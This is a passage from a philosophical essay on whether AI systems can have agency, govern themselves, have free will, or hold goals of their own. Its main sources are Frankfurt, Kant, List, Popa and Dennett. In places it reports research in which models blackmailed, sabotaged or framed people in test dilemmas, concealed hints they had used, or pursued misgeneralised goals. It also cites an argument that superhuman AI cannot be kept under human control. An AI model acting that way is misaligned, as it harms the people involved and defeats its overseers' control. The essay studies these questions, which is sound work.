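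*AI Wellbeing* (2025) supports the functional view more directly. It draws on the most widely accepted accounts of desire, which don't define desire in terms of experience, to argue that things could go well or badly for a language-model agent that felt nothing. Someone who finds that conclusion unbelievable could instead conclude that those accounts of desire must be incomplete.

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) connects feeling with self-maintenance. It describes a program that must keep a simulated body going and learns about that body and its surroundings only through signals, which can mislead it. When signals in one place falsely indicate that it is heading towards a preferred state, the program keeps returning there. An observer could explain this simply as a hijacked reward signal. The paper instead infers from the program's mechanism that it has feelings.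 This inference assumes that such a mechanism produces feeling, and the paper concedes that the problem of other minds remains.

### Sleepers, typists and companies

People often act without being conscious of what moves them, so an action doesn't need a conscious decision behind it. Barandiaran and Almendros describe writers who produce a sentence without consciously composing it, then read it and accept it as their own. A desire doesn't have to be felt all the time either, since Ana still wants to go to Lyon while she is in a dreamless sleep.

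However, the writer and the sleeper are both conscious beings. John Searle held that an unconscious state counts as a belief or desire only if it could in principle become conscious. Ana's desire passes this test because she can wake up and think about Lyon. If her assistant has no experience, none of its states could pass. Unconscious human action therefore shows that a desire need not be felt, but it doesn't show that a being without consciousness can have desires.

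Companies are a harder case for the view that agency requires consciousness, because they seem to have goals and reasons but presumably have no experience of their own. Imagine a railway company with three directors, whose policy is to close a line if it loses money and its trains are needed elsewhere. The first director believes both conditions are met. The second believes only that the line loses money, and the third only that the trains are needed elsewhere. If the directors vote on each condition separately, both get a majority, so the company closes the line and has its reason on record, even though two of the three directors think the policy gives no reason to close it.

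Someone who thinks agency requires consciousness could say that only the directors act, and that "the company decided" is a convenient way of talking about them. She would have to explain why the company did something that most of them thought unjustified. Or she could say that the company is an agent because it has conscious members. On that view, Ana's assistant could be an agent only if the people who use it were parts of it. Companies also come closer than language models to meeting the biological demand, since they earn the money they need to keep going and replace their members over time. Tomczyk (2025), in *Podmiotowość refleksyjna a autonomia sensomotoryczna w kontekście sprawczości sztucznych systemów poznawczych*, argues that the enactive account of agency can help explain how groups act.

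Requiring consciousness rules out fewer kinds of agency than requiring a living body. If only a being with experience can have desires, a system without experience can't reach Sebo's intentional or rational level, but it could still have minimal agency, as a bacterium does. If experience is necessary only for reflecting on one's reasons, such a system is excluded only from the rational level.

If reflection requires access consciousness, a machine could meet that requirement without feeling anything. Several participants in the IVADO symposium thought that access to internal information would be easier to study in machines than consciousness as a whole. The tests in which models often failed to mention hints they had used are relevant to whether models have such access, but they don't settle whether the models lacked access to the hints' influence or had access to it and didn't report it.

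## Can an AI system govern itself?

In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system proposes a hypothesis, designs an experiment to test it and runs the experiment on a robotic platform. It could do this for days with nobody present. Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, points out that we could call this autonomy or just a higher level of automation. The machine has taken over both the human and the mechanical parts of a routine, but people have often decided in advance how it forms hypotheses and designs experiments.

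Such a laboratory has a lot of autonomy in the engineer's sense. In the philosopher's sense, autonomy is self-governance, which depends on what moves the agent to act, and we can't infer that from how long it works alone. An agent can also govern itself under close supervision. The nun who needs permission for every errand may still govern herself. Similarly, if Ana has to approve everything her assistant buys, her approval affects which purchases go through, but not why the assistant proposed them.

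### Wanting to be moved

Harry Frankfurt's account of self-governance, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), starts from the fact that people care which of their desires they act on. Sider defines the terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, and a person's *will* is the desire that succeeds in moving her to act. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is a wish that a certain desire be one's will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug so that she can understand her patients better, but who doesn't want the craving to move her to act.

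Frankfurt compares three addicts. The *unwilling addict* craves the drug but also wants to abstain. He wants to act on the desire to abstain, but he acts on the craving instead. The *willing addict* is happy with his craving and would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it faded, as *Frankfurt's Theory* explains. The *wanton addict* may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought that animals and young children were wantons too.

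The unwilling addict tries to govern himself but fails, and the wanton doesn't try. Frankfurt denies that the willing addict's will is free, because he would act on his craving whatever he thought of it. But he still takes the drug freely, since he is acting on the desire he wants to act on.

A wanton can be highly intelligent. An AI agent might spend a week finding ways to cut a company's computing bill without considering whether that aim should move it. To have a second-order volition, it would need a state that represents one of its own tendencies as the one to act on, and that helps make it act on that tendency. Suppose Ana's assistant learns from its records that it has been telling people that fares are refundable without checking whether they are. If it adds a rule to its notes that makes it check in future, it is acting to change its own tendencies, as the willing addict would act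 to restore his craving if it faded. If it only writes that it ought to check, and then doesn't, it resembles the unwilling addict at best. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much the same with its measurements in the block-building test.

A well-known objection to Frankfurt's account is that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, and a person can be unhappy about having it. A man may want his ambition to determine what he does, and also wish that he didn't want this. If he governs himself in acting on his ambition only when a second-order volition backs it, that volition seems to need the backing of a third-order one, and so on without end.

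Frankfurt had anticipated this objection in his 1971 essay, where he wrote that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a desire. This commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so he no longer questions whether he wants to want it. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that stopping there was arbitrary, since a desire has no special authority just because it is about another desire. Frankfurt later defended the idea by comparing it to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking her answer forever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same total.

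This shows how a person can stop without having infinitely many desires, but it works only if the earlier checks could have revealed a mistake. A language model will say that it endorses honesty, that it endorses endorsing honesty, and so on for as long as anyone keeps asking. Its answers would be like the woman's confidence in her total for the column of figures only if the model could have reached a different answer when it examined the value.

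### Laws one gives oneself

*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) starts from Kant's idea of autonomy as the capacity to "give oneself the law". The willing addict lacks autonomy in this sense when he takes the drug, because he acts on a craving he happens to have and happens to like. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business, lacks it too. He follows a good rule, but he would lose his reason for following it if cheating were profitable.

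Totschnig describes autonomy as deciding for oneself what one's goal or principle will be. Kant's requirement is stricter, because you must also be able to will that everyone act on your principle. His example of a principle that fails is borrowing money on a promise you know you can't keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and there would be no point in making them.

Suppose Ana tells her assistant to get a discount from a hotel by falsely claiming that she has a cheaper offer elsewhere. If every assistant bluffed like this, hotels would stop believing them. A language model can easily write out this argument. To give itself the law, it would have to act on this argument and refuse to bluff, even when bluffing would save Ana money and please her.

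For Kant, it matters whether an agent now follows a principle because it recognises the reasons for it or only for the sake of a reward, not who first wrote the principle down. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values the company intends its Claude models to have, and it plays a crucial role in training them. The models' principles therefore came from outside, but most people also learned from somebody else that lying is wrong.

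### Do trained values carry over?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training that shows a model good behaviour with training that also explains the reasons for it. The study used fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 per cent of runs.

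The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced similar temptations and didn't give in. The rate at which the model gave in fell only to 15 per cent. They then made new transcripts by instructing an assistant to think carefully about its ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets, but in the new set it discussed its values more often. Training on that set brought the rate down to about 3 per cent.

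In another training set, the assistant faced no temptations and instead gave users thoughtful advice about their own dilemmas. This worked as well as a set of temptation transcripts 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. As a last step, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution, and without this step the rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

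Lindsey (2026) is more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of the methods that Kutasov and colleagues tried also generalized poorly. After training on temptations like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report another success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to train away ten problems, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked in longer conversations and on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used. But public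 benchmarks already existed for those problems, and shaping a whole character is probably harder.

If a value affects behaviour only in situations like those in training, the model has probably learned a narrow habit. If it also affects behaviour in new situations, that is evidence of a more general disposition, but not evidence that the model endorses the value. A dog may be gentle with every child it meets and still be a wanton. Bad behaviour can carry over in the same way. The models that learned to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, but this doesn't show that they had considered malice and approved of it.

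Poor carry-over is also consistent with a model endorsing a value. The unwilling addict endorses abstaining but takes the drug anyway. His behaviour shows that he doesn't govern himself, because the desire he endorses isn't the one that moves him.

A model that learned from reasons does not necessarily act on them. Explanations also help a learner see which cases are alike, so a pupil who understands why a formula works will apply it correctly to new problems whether or not she cares about the answers. Also, the "reasons" in these experiments were explanations written for users, not the model's private reasoning.

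Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence that the models were not just memorising the constitution, since the models that recalled it best also tended to behave better in the blackmail test. However, the models' answers matched Claude's values better when the researchers asked "what does Claude think?" than when they asked "what do you think?". This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so that model had not fully adopted the values it could describe.

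A better test of endorsement would be to remove the reason and see whether the behavior changes. Suppose Ana's assistant refuses to bluff because bluffing would mislead the hotel. An experimenter could put it in a negotiating exercise where both sides know that all the offers are invented. If it still refuses, it is probably following a rule against bluffing. If it bluffs in the exercise and later refuses to bluff a real hotel, the reason it gave seems to be affecting what it does.

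We could also check whether a model can reject a value. An experimenter might train one copy of a model to be honest and another to give better service to customers with short names, using equally fluent arguments for both. If each copy examines its value and approves of it, we learn little, because the approval only repeats the training. If the second copy decides that its rule is silly and tries to stop following it, that would be much better evidence of a second-order volition.

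### Could an AI revise its final goal?

An agent usually rejects one of its values in the light of others. It is harder to see how an agent could reject its *final goal*, the one that all its other goals serve. Totschnig attributes to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others the view that a rational agent would never do this, and he calls their reasoning the *finality argument*. According to this argument, a rational agent judges every action by its final goal, and giving up a goal makes the agent less likely to achieve it. Suppose an AI system's final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It expects to make a million paper clips if it keeps this goal and a thousand if it changes its goal to making staples. It will keep the goal, however many staples it could have made, because it judges the change by the number of paper clips. In Bostrom's scenario, such a system becomes far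 more intelligent than we are and turns the universe into paper clips.

People sometimes change their ultimate goals, as when a political activist decides to live for her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that she never had a single final goal. In their view, evolution left people with a jumble of instincts and social influences, and different ones guide behavior at different times, but engineers could build a machine without this flaw.

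Totschnig's first response is that what a goal means to an agent depends on what the agent believes. Suppose an AI system with the goal of making paper clips has used up all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, as material. If the system decided that a bent piece of wire was no longer a paper clip in those conditions, it would stop well before it had used up the universe. Stating the goal in more technical language wouldn't fix its meaning permanently, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, and theories change. For example, we wouldn't know how to follow an instruction today to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

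This shows that fixed wording doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. Totschnig goes further and says that reinterpreting a goal amounts in practice to full autonomy. But a builder who has to work out what her client means by "a sunny kitchen" is still following the client's instructions, because she is deciding how to understand the goal and not whether to have it.

Totschnig's other argument does concern whether to have the goal. An AI system with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. Totschnig thinks we should expect it to change its original goal, regardless of whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. He concludes that we needn't fear a paper-clip machine, but also can't hope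 to keep a superhuman AI under our control.

Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but it has a gap. A system could understand that people expect goals to be justified without caring whether its own goal was. In Frankfurt's terms, Totschnig assumes that a sufficiently intelligent agent couldn't be a wanton, but the concept of intelligence doesn't rule that out.

The finality argument also proves less than it seems to. It applies only to an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal, including whether to keep that goal. Current language-model agents don't clearly have such a goal. Training gives them many dispositions, which can conflict, and they might revise one in light of another, as people do. Even for an agent with a single final goal, the argument shows only that the agent wouldn't *choose* to change that goal. Further training could still change the goal, although that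 would not be self-governance.

### Free will in a deterministic machine

An agent doesn't have to change its goals to govern itself. When the Church asked Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms, he is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett used the case to argue that a free choice doesn't need alternatives. List replies that Luther did have an alternative, although he couldn't have taken it without abandoning his values. For List, free will requires three things:

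- *Intentional agency:* the system acts towards goals on the basis of its beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities:* it has more than one course of action to choose from.
- *Causal control:* its beliefs and desires are what make the difference to how it acts.

Causal control has two parts. Suppose Ana's assistant buys the 8:10 ticket because it wants a refundable fare. It wouldn't have bought the ticket without that desire, and with the same desire it would still have bought it in slightly different circumstances, such as if the fares had been listed in another order. The exact electrical state of the hardware isn't a difference-maker in this way, because the assistant would have bought the same ticket if a few details of that state had been different. A program that always buys the first ticket on the list also lacks causal control, because changing the order would change the purchase.

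List tests whether a system meets the three conditions by asking whether we need them to explain what it does. He borrows this method from Dennett's intentional stance, but he treats a successful explanation only as evidence that the system meets the conditions, just as a driving licence is only evidence that someone can drive.

Alternative possibilities seem to be the hardest condition for a computer to meet. If developers switch off the random sampling, the machine's exact state determines what the assistant does next. List's answer is that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Let M be the state of wanting a refundable ticket and believing that the 8:10 and the 8:25 are equally good. Many exact states of the machine would count as M, and they might lead to different results:

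m₁ → buys the 8:10

m₂ → buys the 8:25

The assistant can only buy the 8:10 given m₁, but it could buy either given M. Beliefs, desires and choices exist only at the level of M, so List thinks we should ask at that level what the agent can do.

An opponent could say the same of a coin. If we know only that it was tossed, it could land either way, but its exact motion determines the result. List can reply that the coin has no beliefs or desires, so it isn't choosing. The opponent may still insist that an assistant in state m₁ was never going to buy the 8:25, and that leaving out the details doesn't give it the ability to do so. But if human brains are also deterministic, the same argument would show that people never have alternatives. Almost 60 per cent of philosophers in a recent survey thought free will was compatible with determinism.

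The example also depends on the two trains being equally good. If M includes a firm preference for the earlier train, perhaps every exact state leads to the 8:10. For such cases, List argues instead that when we explain a choice by someone's preferences, we explain why she did one thing *rather than another*, so we assume that she had options. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, for example. His friends can predict this, but he thinks the choice is still up to him. This is a reasonable way to talk about options, but the argument no longer relies on M leaving more than one future open.

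### Is this too easy?

List would attribute free will to a system only where treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative. A chess computer picks the move that scores best, and a thermostat "chooses" whether to turn on the heating, but he wouldn't attribute free will to either. We can describe the chess computer as a device that turns each position into the next by a fixed rule, and the thermostat as a simple mechanism. We often can't explain people's behaviour without referring to their choices, and List thinks the same could be true of a sufficiently complex AI system.

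This probably doesn't exclude the chess computer, which Dennett used as an example precisely because someone playing against it has no other practical way to predict its moves. List also admits in a footnote that the fixed rule may have to mention the program's goal, in which case we haven't really got rid of the choice. If practical difficulty is what counts, better tools for studying neural networks could remove our grounds for attributing free will to a model that hadn't changed. List could reply that the model would still have free will and we would only have lost some evidence for it, but then the difficulty of explaining a system in other ways was never very strong evidence.

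Even if List can draw the line in the right place, free will in his sense falls short of self-governance. He thinks great apes probably have free will, and he separates it from the capacity for moral responsibility, which also requires moral thought. A clever wanton could have beliefs and desires, choose among several options, and act because of what he wants, without having any view about which desires should guide his choices.

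### What is up to the system

Van Lier takes her demand that some things be "up to" an agent from the philosopher Helen Steward, who holds that agents settle matters that could have gone otherwise. An animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat, which route to take to its food and how fast to go. More sophisticated agents may settle more of what they do, as well as how they do it. Van Lier adds Edmund Husserl's idea of "indeterminate determinability". An agent's nature, history and surroundings give its behaviour a stable pattern, but the agent can always depart from it.

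A language model seems to fit this description, because its probabilities produce a pattern and random sampling produces departures from it. But a random draw isn't a choice, so sampling doesn't mean that the result is up to the model. Steward thinks that agency is impossible in a fully deterministic world, so redescribing the machine wouldn't be enough for her. On List's view, the assistant could still have alternatives with the sampling switched off.

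Van Lier reaches no verdict on language models, but asks whether they can choose not to respond, or settle anything without a prompt. Current agents can decline tasks, and some start work on a schedule, though a person has usually set it. List doesn't think needing a prompt rules out free will. He compares systems that need one to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

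Ana's assistant seems to decide much of how it books her trip, such as which site to search first. To govern itself, it would also have to decide some of what it does, such as whether to bluff the hotel when Ana tells it to. If it refused because the bluff would mislead the hotel, but would have bluffed in an exercise where nobody was misled, its refusal would depend on its own assessment of that reason. This would be true even if Ana read every message before it was sent.

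## Are an AI system's goals its own or its makers'?

Ana's assistant may work out for itself which site to search and which train to book. But it looks for a ticket only because Ana asked for one, and it does what Ana asks only because a company trained it to follow instructions. Some writers conclude that such a system has no goals of its own. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, describes AI systems as complex tools that carry out somebody else's purpose, and denies that they have agency in any meaningful sense. The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre took a milder view at the IVADO symposium. According to Facal, he accepted that AI agents interact with and adapt to their surroundings, but thought they lacked self-directedness because their goals come from outside.

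### Popa's argument

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argued for a more careful position in 2021. She thinks that AI systems can act, but that their agency depends on ours. Her case has roughly seven steps:

1. A system is an agent only if it pursues goals. Running without human intervention isn't enough.
2. The top-level goals of an AI system come from the people who design it.
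3. Any goals that the system sets for itself are sub-goals, which serve the top-level ones.
4. A goal belongs to whoever set it.
5. So an AI system pursues human goals, not its own.
6. An agent that doesn't pursue its own goals has only minimal agency.
7. So an AI system has only minimal agency, and even that depends on human agency.

Popa doesn't state step 4, but she needs something like it to get from who set the goals to whose goals they are.

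Her main example is a program that monitors a person's mental health. It can learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance, so it does more than a chatbot that matches each input to a fixed reply. When the signs are unclear, it overestimates the risk that the person will harm herself. To explain this, we have to include the designers' reasons as well as how the software works. They wanted people to seek help, and thought a false alarm was better than a missed crisis. If the program decides to suggest a helpline, making that suggestion is a sub-goal, because it serves the designers' aim of improving the person's health.

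Popa extends this to artificial organisms that could reproduce. Scientists might design them to reproduce because breeding a new generation is cheaper than building one. The offspring would then exist because of the scientists' goals, whereas a rabbit's offspring exist because of the rabbit's biology. Popa also cites a 2019 review by Ezenkwu and Starkey, which found that most approaches to machine autonomy did not yet let a system identify its own goals.

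Popa holds that a system that follows somebody else's goal can still have minimal agency. She takes the conditions for this from Barandiaran and colleagues, who would reject her use of them because they require an agent's norms to be its own. She keeps the word "agency" because it separates AI systems from simpler artifacts. A hammer's shape shows what it is for, but the route from a learning system's design to its behaviour is long and hard to follow, so it helps to know what the system is aiming at.

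### Can we leave the makers out?

Popa developed her argument partly against definitions of agency that don't mention goals. The best known is in Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They think that whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning the choice of which features to observe. At a given level, an agent is interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning it can also change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes.

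One example is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. Menace has a box for each of about 300 positions, and each colour of bead in a box stands for a possible move. The operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a win, he replaces each bead he used with four of the same colour. After a draw he replaces it with two, and after a loss he leaves it out. If a box starts with one bead in each of four colours, a single win raises the chance of repeating that move from 1/4 to 4/7. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

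At the level of a single game, Menace isn't an agent, because an observer can't see it adapt. At the level of a whole tournament it is one, because the observer sees its play improve. If the observer can also see inside the boxes, Menace is again not an agent at that level, because its play changes only by a fixed rule for adding and removing beads.

If Michie had added beads after losses and removed them after wins, the same boxes would have learned to lose, and Menace would still have met all three conditions. So we can't tell from the definition what Menace is trying to do. Floridi and Sanders left goals out on purpose and think they could easily add them. Popa thinks that if we leave goals out, we miss the purpose of the machine's behaviour.

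She is right that we need to mention the goal, but this doesn't show that we need to mention who set it. A spectator at the tournament who had never heard of Michie could work out that Menace was getting better at not losing.

Johnson, in *Computer systems*, gives a different reason for including people in the explanation of what a computer system does. She thinks the designer, the system and the user all contribute to it together. She attributes "intentionality" to all three, though for the system she means that somebody has set it up to respond to inputs in certain ways, which is closer to having a function than to being about something. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. The mine's designer and the soldiers who laid it never intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

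Johnson says the same about a program that breaks into computers over the internet and learns to do it better. Its designer and user may not know exactly how it works, but "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." This is true of the rule by which it learns, but not of everything it learns. Michie wrote the rule for the beads without deciding which opening Menace would come to prefer. Popa reports that Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, make the more modest point that a designer's intentions constrain what a system does even at levels of abstraction that hide them. That seems correct, but an agent can have goals of its own within constraints, just as a prisoner can still want to leave prison.

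### Grown and made

At the IVADO symposium, Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people work with AI, drew on Aristotle's distinction between *physis* (nature) and *techne* (craft). According to Facal, she argued that natural beings have an internal source of purpose, while artifacts get their purposes from someone else, and that current AI systems are closer to artifacts.

Aristotle illustrates the distinction with a wooden bed. If you buried it and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would grow into a tree, not another bed. The tendency to grow belongs to the wood, but the carpenter made it a bed. Similarly, if everyone stopped maintaining Ana's assistant, it would not keep looking for trains.

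But some natural beings have purposes that people gave them. Over many generations, breeders selected collies that were good at gathering sheep. The herding serves the shepherd, and collies wouldn't herd as they do if people hadn't wanted them to. Yet a collie in a town with no sheep may try to round up children in a park. Nobody wants it to, so it would be strange to say that the urge belongs to the shepherd and not the dog.

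Training a neural network is more like breeding dogs than carpentry in how little of the result the maker shapes directly. A carpenter shapes each part of a bed to suit her plan. AI developers choose what to reward, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever in the network brings the reward, often without anyone knowing how it works. An AI assistant still differs from a collie in many ways, including that it isn't alive. But whether something grew or was made doesn't settle whether its goals are its own.

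### Where a goal came from and whose it is

Step 4 of Popa's argument, that a goal belongs to whoever set it, is false of people. Suppose a girl takes up chess because her father wants a champion in the family. Twenty years later he is dead, and she still plays to win. The goal is now hers, even though it came from him. To judge whose goal it is, we need to know what sustains it now and whom it benefits, as well as where it came from.

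| Goal | Where it came from | What sustains it now | Whom it benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman's aim of winning at chess | Her father | Her own interest in the game | Her |
| A smoker's desire for a cigarette | Advertising, friends and nicotine | Changes in her brain | Mostly the tobacco company |
| A collie's urge to herd | Breeders | The dog's brain | The shepherd |
| An AI assistant's aim of getting Ana a ticket | Ana | Her message and the model's trained tendency to follow instructions | Ana |

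The smoker's desire came from other people and mostly benefits other people, but it is still her desire. If she hates having it, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, it isn't her own in the stronger sense that self-governance requires, but she is still the one who has it. So a goal's origin and beneficiary don't determine whose it is. It matters more whether something in the agent keeps the goal in place and leads the agent to act on it.

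By this standard, the assistant's aim of getting a ticket is partly borrowed. If Ana cancels the trip, a good assistant drops the aim at once. A courier also stops trying to deliver a parcel when the sender cancels, but until then, delivering it is her aim. She takes on the sender's aims because she has a lasting aim of her own, such as earning a living. The assistant's closest equivalent is its trained tendency to do what users ask. This tendency is in the model's weights, so it would remain if Ana stopped using the assistant or the company went out of business. If the assistant has any lasting goal of its own, this tendency is a better candidate than getting the ticket.

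Popa could replace step 4 with the claim that an agent's own goals are the ones it sets itself. She comes close to this when she writes that only advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue their own goals. But people don't choose their most basic goals from scratch. They start with desires from biology and upbringing, and revise some in light of others. So nobody would have their own goals if that required choosing them from scratch. If it only requires being able to revise them, then whether an AI system has its own goals depends on what it can do now, not on who built it. Chai and Railton make the related argument that agency in general doesn't require goals to come from outside, since natural agents form and change their final goals as well as their plans.

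Popa has a better argument, about explanation. A butterfly's colours seem to be there to fool predators, but natural selection explains them without a designer. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called such explanations *quasi-teleological*. By contrast, Popa points out, talk of an AI system's purposes isn't just a metaphor, because someone designed the system to do a job. An explanation of its behaviour that leaves out that person is incomplete.

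That is true, but one event can have two good explanations. Popa herself borrows an example from R. G. Collingwood, in which a highway engineer blames a car accident on the road surface and a police officer blames the driver. Both can be right. In the same way, Ana's assistant may be looking for refundable fares both because its developers wanted a useful product and because it is trying to get Ana a refundable ticket.

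### Borrowed meaning

A related argument starts from meaning. The words "refundable ticket" on paper are about tickets only because people use them that way, whereas Ana's thought about a refundable ticket is about tickets whether or not anybody interprets it. The philosopher John Searle concludes that thoughts have *original* or *intrinsic* intentionality, while words and computers have only *derived* intentionality. If he is right, Ana's assistant has the goal of getting a ticket only in a derived sense, since its internal states are about tickets only because of us.

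Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) starts with a machine that fits Searle's view quite well. An American drinks machine goes into a certain state when somebody puts in a quarter. Someone then ships it to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same weight, size and material as a quarter and so put the machine into the same state. If its new owner chose it to accept these coins, the state now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a fake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so its state seems to get its meaning from the people who use it.

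Dennett then imagines a much more sophisticated machine. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself put to sleep in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over 400 years. If you leave it in one place, someone might build a motorway through it, so you put it inside a giant mobile robot. You will be asleep, so the robot must make its own plans. It has to find fuel, avoid danger and decide whether to cooperate with other people's robots, which compete with it for supplies. It derives these secondary goals from its ultimate goal of keeping you alive, and some of them may take a century to achieve. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you for a different mission.

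On Searle's view, this robot doesn't really plan or decide anything, because its intentionality comes from you. Dennett replies that if serving an outside purpose makes the robot's intentionality derived, ours is derived too. Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't act quickly or find things out, so natural selection produced bodies and brains that can. Dennett accepts that our intentionality is derived, and thinks no deeper kind exists.

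If the analogy works, it also counts against step 3 of Popa's argument. In relation to her genes, Ana's career and her trip to Lyon are at best sub-goals that serve reproduction, but nobody concludes that they aren't Ana's. People can also act against the goal of reproduction by choosing not to have children, just as the robot could abandon its owner.

### Where the comparison with genes fails

The most obvious difference is that the robot's designer has intentions and genes don't. The designer can want the robot to protect her, and be disappointed if it leaves her by the roadside. Dennett acknowledges this, saying that genes "could not be more stupid" and that natural selection has no foresight. But he thinks natural selection can still favour a design for a particular reason, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because of the sound they make.

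This difference matters if we want to know what something is *for*. The robot has a literal purpose that someone gave it, and we don't, unless a god designed us. But the difference doesn't show that the robot has no goals. Suppose an exact duplicate of the robot came into existence by chance. It would look for fuel and bargain with its rivals just as the original does. It would be odd if the duplicate had goals and the original didn't, just because someone designed the original.

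A defender of Searle could answer that neither robot has goals, or that a thing's history helps determine what its states mean. The second answer works well for the drinks machine, because nothing inside it favours quarters over quarter-balboas. But the robot detects when it is running out of fuel and changes course, so its own workings favour some outcomes over others, which is at least a reason to think it has goals, whoever built it.

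In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers found it too radical to suggest that natural selection gives our thoughts their meaning, when the biology behind the suggestion was not controversial. But someone can accept that natural selection shaped our bodies without accepting that it gives our thoughts their meaning. In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, Nanay (2006) argues that natural selection can't explain what Dennett needs it to explain. Nanay thinks that when we call a computer's intentionality derived, we mean that the programmer's design is enough to explain what its states are for. So Dennett has to show that selection is enough to explain what our minds are for.

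There are two problems with this. First, philosophers disagree about whether selection ever explains why an individual has a trait. Suppose an animal has two offspring. One has a useful new trait and passes it on to her daughter. The other lacks it and dies young. According to Elliott Sober, the daughter has the trait because of a mutation and inheritance, and the other offspring's death has nothing to do with it, since selection removes traits but doesn't create them. Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain a trait when changes build up over many generations.

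Even if Neander is right, the explanation has to link my heart to my ancestors' hearts. We say that mine is for pumping blood because selection favoured theirs for doing so, and we need a reason to count mine and theirs as the same kind of thing. Having the same function can't be the reason, because function is what we wanted to explain. Having the same shape won't do either, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Having copies of the same genes isn't enough, because the genes for an eagle's wing descend from those for an ancient amphibian's foreleg, and wings and legs are different kinds of thing.

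Nanay's second problem would also undermine the standard evolutionary explanation of what hearts are for, and most biologists would sooner look for a better way to classify hearts than give that explanation up. The other half of his comparison, designed artifacts, has changed more since 2006. A designer's plan plausibly explains the function of a corkscrew or a calculator in full, but it is much less plausible that it explains what every state of a trained network is about. If Ana's assistant has a state that represents refundable tickets, that state developed during training on text and tasks, and no engineer wrote it. Nanay noted that as AI systems acquired abilities without built-in routines, it was becoming more promising to deny that their intentionality was derived at all. He claims only that Dennett's way of defending thinking computers fails, not that computers can't think.

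Fred Dretske, whose theory of agency also depends on learning, offered Dennett a compromise. He thought an artifact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have it when first built. Its states would come to mean something through its own history of dealing with the world, so the engineers would no longer be the only source of their meaning. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the learning period, when a state gets its meaning, and later use, when it can be mistaken, and he doubted that such a line exists.

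Animals have no clear point at which learning ends, but many language models have something close to one, because developers stop training, fix the weights and release the model. Fodor's objection is therefore weaker against Dretske's view of such models than against his view of animals. The objection would become strong again if developers let a model keep learning while people used it.

### Goals that nobody specified

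Step 2 of Popa's argument is that an AI system's top-level goals come from its designers. But designers shape a neural network's goals only indirectly, by choosing the examples and rewards that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. The result can differ from what they wanted. The reward may be wrong, as with the vacuum cleaner that scores points for collecting dirt. Or the reward may be right, but the system learns to pursue something else that happened to coincide with it during training. Researchers call this second failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

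Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave early demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided monsters and jumped over obstacles, so it had kept its abilities but was using them to get to the wrong place.

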